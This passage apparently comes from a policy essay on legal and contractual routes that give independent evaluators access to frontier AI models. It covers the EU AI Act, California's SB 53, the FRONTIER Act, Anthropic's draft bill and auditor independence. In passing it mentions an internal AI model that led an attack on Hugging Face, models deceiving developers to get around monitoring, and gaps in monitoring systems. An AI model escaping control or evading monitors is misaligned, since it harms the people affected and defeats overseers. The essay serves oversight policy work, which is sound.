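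Developers can also lower the antitrust risk without waiting for anyone. An outside body can write the terms, as the AI Evaluator Forum did, and each company can decide for itself whether to accept them. Amodei chose a legally safe form when he wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Altman's promise a few days later looks like ordinary competition for a good reputation. Antitrust law is a bad excuse for a developer not to improve its own terms, because no law requires it to ask a competitor first.

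### Lessons for an access scheme

The Microsoft orders are still useful models for an access scheme, whether a contract or a law written for AI creates it.

Deadlines should depend on events that the developer can't easily postpone or redefine. The American order tied its deadline to a large beta, which gave outsiders time to prepare before Windows went on sale. For AI, the start of widespread use inside the company would be a better trigger than public release, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Delay must also have consequences for the developer before the appeals are over. A simple rule might postpone a model's wider use by ten days if an evaluator gets access ten days late.

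The scheme needs a permanent monitor who understands the technology and has clear legal authority. Kollar-Kotelly could not have tested thousands of pages of protocols herself. The European trustee's failure shows why the monitor's powers, funding and term should be settled in advance. The public could not learn from the American committee's reports how badly the documentation was going. To avoid this, an AI monitor could report confidential details to a regulator and publish a short account of what the developer had supplied, what it had refused and how late it was.

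The monitor should test whether evaluators can use the access they are given. Microsoft delivered thousands of pages that looked compliant but proved inadequate when engineers tried to build something from them. An AI developer could similarly supply a huge archive of logs without explaining the labels. The monitor could ask an evaluator to reproduce one of the developer's own safety results using only the material supplied. It could also have the developer hide a known gap in a copy of its monitoring system and see whether the evaluator finds it. If a competent team fails these tests, the access may be inadequate even though the developer has supplied everything on the list.

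Page and Childers' criticism is relevant here. The test should cover what evaluators need to answer their question, or the developer may spend years documenting systems that nobody wants to examine. The number of faults is a poor measure of progress because one missing log could matter more than a thousand spelling mistakes.

Finally, a security exception should specify the information it protects. The American order protected information such as keys and tokens, whose disclosure would directly endanger particular systems. An AI version could cover passwords, model weights and the exact settings of filters in current use. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce covers every result about an internal-only model, which is too broad because many of those results would not help a thief or an attacker. A developer that invokes the exception should have to explain the danger to the monitor, who could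 then see whether a redacted version or a supervised visit would be safe enough.

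## Which rules outside competition law could secure access?

A safety law can give access to evaluators such as METR, which get little help from competition law because they have no product to sell. The European Union already has such a law. California and New York require developers to publish and report information, but their laws don't give outside evaluators access. A bill in the US Congress would let private evaluators see more than any of these laws does.

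### The EU's power to examine models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to be in this class. The European Commission's AI Office can ask the developer for documents. If these don't settle whether the company is complying, or if the office is investigating a serious risk, it can examine the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the examination, and it can demand access through an API or other means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

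The developer has no say over who examines it, which is unusual among these rules. But the power belongs to the Commission, so METR could use it only if the Commission hired METR. Officials must protect trade secrets and don't have to publish what they find. The act mainly concerns models put on the European market, so it might not cover a research prototype like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission could enforce these rules only from August 2, 2026.

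For routine testing, the Code of Practice matters more. Developers that sign it agree to outside tests before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer chooses the evaluator and is the first to judge what access is "appropriate". The code doesn't define that word, so a developer that withheld token probabilities could argue that it had met the standard, and the AI Office would have to show otherwise.

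The code is more specific about testing after release. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They must not sue these evaluators or close their accounts over their findings, provided the evaluators follow some basic rules. They usually can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. This is close to a safe harbour, but it protects only evaluators whose applications the developer has accepted. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

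### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Before the bill passed, *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025) described its main parts as published safety frameworks, risk disclosures and whistleblower protections. A large developer must state how far it used outside evaluators, but it can comply by stating that it used none. The whistleblower protections cover employees, so they probably don't cover an embedded evaluator with "employee-like access".

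Outsiders can't ask to investigate an incident they don't know about. SB 53 makes developers report a "critical safety incident" to the state, usually within 15 days, but it defines the term narrowly. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report it as a loss of control. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

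Europe has a similar problem, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems, not the models they are built on. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that regulators should interpret the definition according to its purpose, which includes telling governments about risks that only developers can see.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up a state office to oversee them. Like SB 53, it gives outside evaluators no right to examine a model.

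### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would create such a right. A developer that over three years earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. One that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework was good enough.

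The licensed evaluator could see unredacted records, inspect systems and talk to staff, as far as its work reasonably required. It would look at models the company uses only internally as well as those it sells. The developer could set security rules, but only narrow ones, and the evaluator would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. Each report would then go through these steps:

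1. At least every six months, the evaluator sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the evaluator what it will fix.
3. Within another seven days, the evaluator gives its opinion on whether those fixes are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Because the report goes to the developer and the government at the same time, the developer can't soften it before the government reads it. In the public version, the developer could cut trade secrets and anything it needed to withhold to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", but it would have to describe and justify each cut. The withheld material might include the kind of gap that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask for a review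 of cuts they thought too broad, but the bill gives the evaluator and the public no way to start one. The bill also exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests.

A company that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. For a company that had just passed the $5 billion mark, that is about 22% of its average annual revenue. A much richer company might accept the fine, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to order it to comply. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to give access, a legal duty changed the result only if it also covered publication, a condition the bill partly meets.

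The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident is also better than California's. It covers the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control over a model whether or not anyone is hurt. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, still wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

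The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and the Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the bill would not cover some of them.

The bill would stop states from filling such gaps. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, states could not add their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and the targets are SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. That looks like a good trade for evaluators, since neither SB 53 nor RAISE gives them access.

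OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but the bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on July 23. On September 16, Brett Guthrie, who chairs one of the committees, was asked about a vote on a bipartisan AI proposal, probably this one. He gave no date and said a vote might not come until the following year, according to Mark (2026), in *No AI regulation until next year*. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

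### Anthropic's rival draft

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes how evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

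Anthropic's draft resembles the FRONTIER Act in these respects, but it has no licences. Evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order and defend it afterwards. Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

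The draft seems to conflict with Anthropic's other statements. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology develops. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind the draft, calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure evaluators have funding and enough access.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that people read a circulated bill as what its backers are asking for. Congress would probably read it that way too, and a lawmaker who wants a weaker FRONTIER Act can now point to a text from the company best known for caution.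 Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft. Cimino's specific concession was about the wording that overrides state laws, and changing that would not fix the lack of standards for evaluators.

Anthropic treated METR more generously in its own offices than in this draft. OpenAI backed the stricter bill but gave its assessors narrower terms. A developer's lobbying and its treatment of evaluators are evidently poor guides to each other.

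### A standards body run by the industry

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed setting up a body to test advanced models before release. According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, the idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who proposed a US-led organization modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against it.

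FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them. It works because federal law makes most brokers join and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A similar body for AI developers without that backing could do nothing about a company that stayed out, as Meta might. Its members would also choose and pay their own examiner.

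Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, argued in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can find problems, but somebody has to be able to make the company fix them. In September the companies were still only talking.

### A legal right to data

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders rights that none of these AI rules does. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 lets researchers obtain internal data about the risks these services pose to the public:

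1. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must show a link to a research organization, independence from commercial interests, sources of funding and a plan for protecting the data.
2. If the regulator approves, it tells the platform to supply the data.
3. The platform has 15 days to object. It may do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must then suggest an alternative.
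4. The researcher must publish the results free of charge.

The regulator selects the researchers, who choose their own questions, and the platform can't veto their findings. A similar rule for AI might let a university team ask for a sample of the dangerous requests that a developer's monitor had missed. The developer could offer a version without customers' names, but it could not simply refuse to provide the data.

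The results so far are less impressive than the design. Regulators could only start approving researchers for access to internal data on October 29, 2025, and a year is short for this kind of research. A simpler right, to data that is already public, has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. The Commission opened a case against X that December and took two years to reach the fine described earlier. In October 2025 it also provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. A two-year wait would be even worse for AI, because the developer might have replaced the model before the evaluator got access.

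Article 40 doesn't cover AI models as such. A chatbot's search feature might count as a very large search engine, but researchers would then get data on how the service affects the public, and probably not the model's activations.

### Safe harbours for uninvited researchers

Uninvited researchers can already use the models, so they most need protection from punishment. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that developers promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and report flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to close their accounts (a technical one). Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, so that the developer wouldn't decide alone who deserved protection.

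Vetting would also help answer the objection that people copying models would claim to be safety researchers. Some certainly would, given that companies that copy models have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts. Brundage and colleagues likewise favour a targeted safe harbour, which would protect researchers and auditors who follow established good practice. That is sensible, but strict conditions could exclude hobbyists working at home, who are most likely to lose an account without anyone noticing.

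Changing copyright law would not be enough. In 2024 US officials turned down a request to exempt this kind of research from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because the researchers' main problems, such as closed accounts, had other causes. The FRONTIER Act would let the public report incidents confidentially to the government, but officials would not be required to read these reports, as they would be for developers' reports. The bill also wouldn't protect anyone's account. No American law described here contains a safe harbour.

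| Rule | Who gets access, and to what | Who chooses them | Who controls publication | Main sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission or its experts; documents, models, source code | Commission | Commission, subject to secrecy rules | Fine of up to 3% of revenue | Enforceable since August |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators; "appropriate" access | Developer | Evaluator, usually after at most 30 business days, for tests after release | None of its own | Voluntary, in use |
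| SB 53 | No outside evaluators | Nobody | Developer, for its own reports | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act | No outside evaluators | Nobody | Developer, for its own reports | Fines | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors and licensed evaluators; records, staff, systems | Developer, from licensed organizations for the second check | Developer redacts; officials can review | Up to $1 million a day; court orders | Bill in the House |
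| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators; company practices and models | Developer | Evaluator would publish a review, under Anthropic's framework | Court order against a dangerous model | Draft under revision |
| Industry body | Examiners; models before release | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Discussed in September |
| Article 40 | Approved researchers; platform data | National regulator | Researcher | Fine of up to 6% of revenue | In force, but not written for AI models |

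### Who counts as independent?

Most of these rules depend on evaluators being independent. The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to define independence in AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires the evaluator to have "sufficient technical access" to assess what it is testing. The developer must not control the evaluator's organization or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. Reports can include a checklist showing how well the evaluation met these conditions.

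The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks this standard is too low. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspect those companies.

People involved in AEF-1 responded by pointing him to the standard, and he reports no other reply. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on December 3, then went through its rules and found several gaps:

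- The checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the same time. It doesn't ask about recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks about the previous 48 months.
- The standard bars control by the developer under test but not by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule out the arrangement.
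- An evaluator may go easy on a developer in the hope of being invited back, and the standard can't prevent that.
- Donors can hold stakes in AI companies without the evaluator having to disclose them.

One of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. A member of the team was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, but METR could still correctly answer on the checklist that nobody worked for both organizations. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's published disclosures, which went further than the question required. Another organization might not disclose such talks, so AEF-1 would be better if it included a direct question about them. The monitors of Microsoft's 2002 court order had to have gone a year without working for Microsoft or its competitors.

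His complaint about funding is harder to act on. METR refuses money from AI companies, and if it also had to refuse every donor with AI investments, it might have to rely on governments, which have their own interests. Few people understand frontier models without having worked near one, so a ban on former employees would exclude much of the expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people moving in either direction, which seems better than a ban. METR's own investigators also worry about the hope of future invitations, as they admitted after the Hugging Face inquiry. Disclosure can't remove that hope, but it would matter less if someone other than the developer decided which investigators to invite back.

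### When the company pays its own auditor

Accountants have long had this problem, because companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been earning large consulting fees from it. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay, but independent directors, rather than managers, now hire the auditor. Auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to the same client, and the partner in charge must change every five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

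The FRONTIER Act copies some of this. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the evaluator had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That should make evaluators less willing to please their clients. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient evaluator could attract business for years before anything exposed it. The bill would also protect licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, whereas investors can sue a careless financial auditor.

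An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better way to pay auditors. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

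Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI company is safe, and few organizations can judge that, so random assignment might send a developer an unsuitable evaluator. Congress could still adopt the central fund and the rechecks. Developers would pay a fee to the Commerce Department, which would choose a qualified evaluator and sometimes ask another to repeat part of the work. The FRONTIER Act already lets the department order an extra assessment to test an earlier one's findings, but under the act the developer would still choose and pay its regular evaluator.

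### What is left for safety tool makers

None of these rules gives the maker of a safety monitor a right to an interface. Article 40 excludes researchers with commercial interests, and the AI Act's examination powers belong to the Commission. Rules that require developers to manage risks may increase demand for monitors, but a developer can meet that demand with its own product.

The most useful provision is probably the FRONTIER Act clause that lets a licensed evaluator delegate parts of an assessment to a specialist. A company with good software for attacking monitors could get work this way, along with access to systems it would never see as an ordinary supplier. But the specialist would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the evaluator, so Apollo might have to choose between assessing OpenAI under the act and selling Watcher to it. A tool maker that a developer had shut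 out would have fewer commercial ties that could create a conflict, but its access would end with the assessment. It would still need the developer's consent or a competition case to make its product work with that developer's agent.
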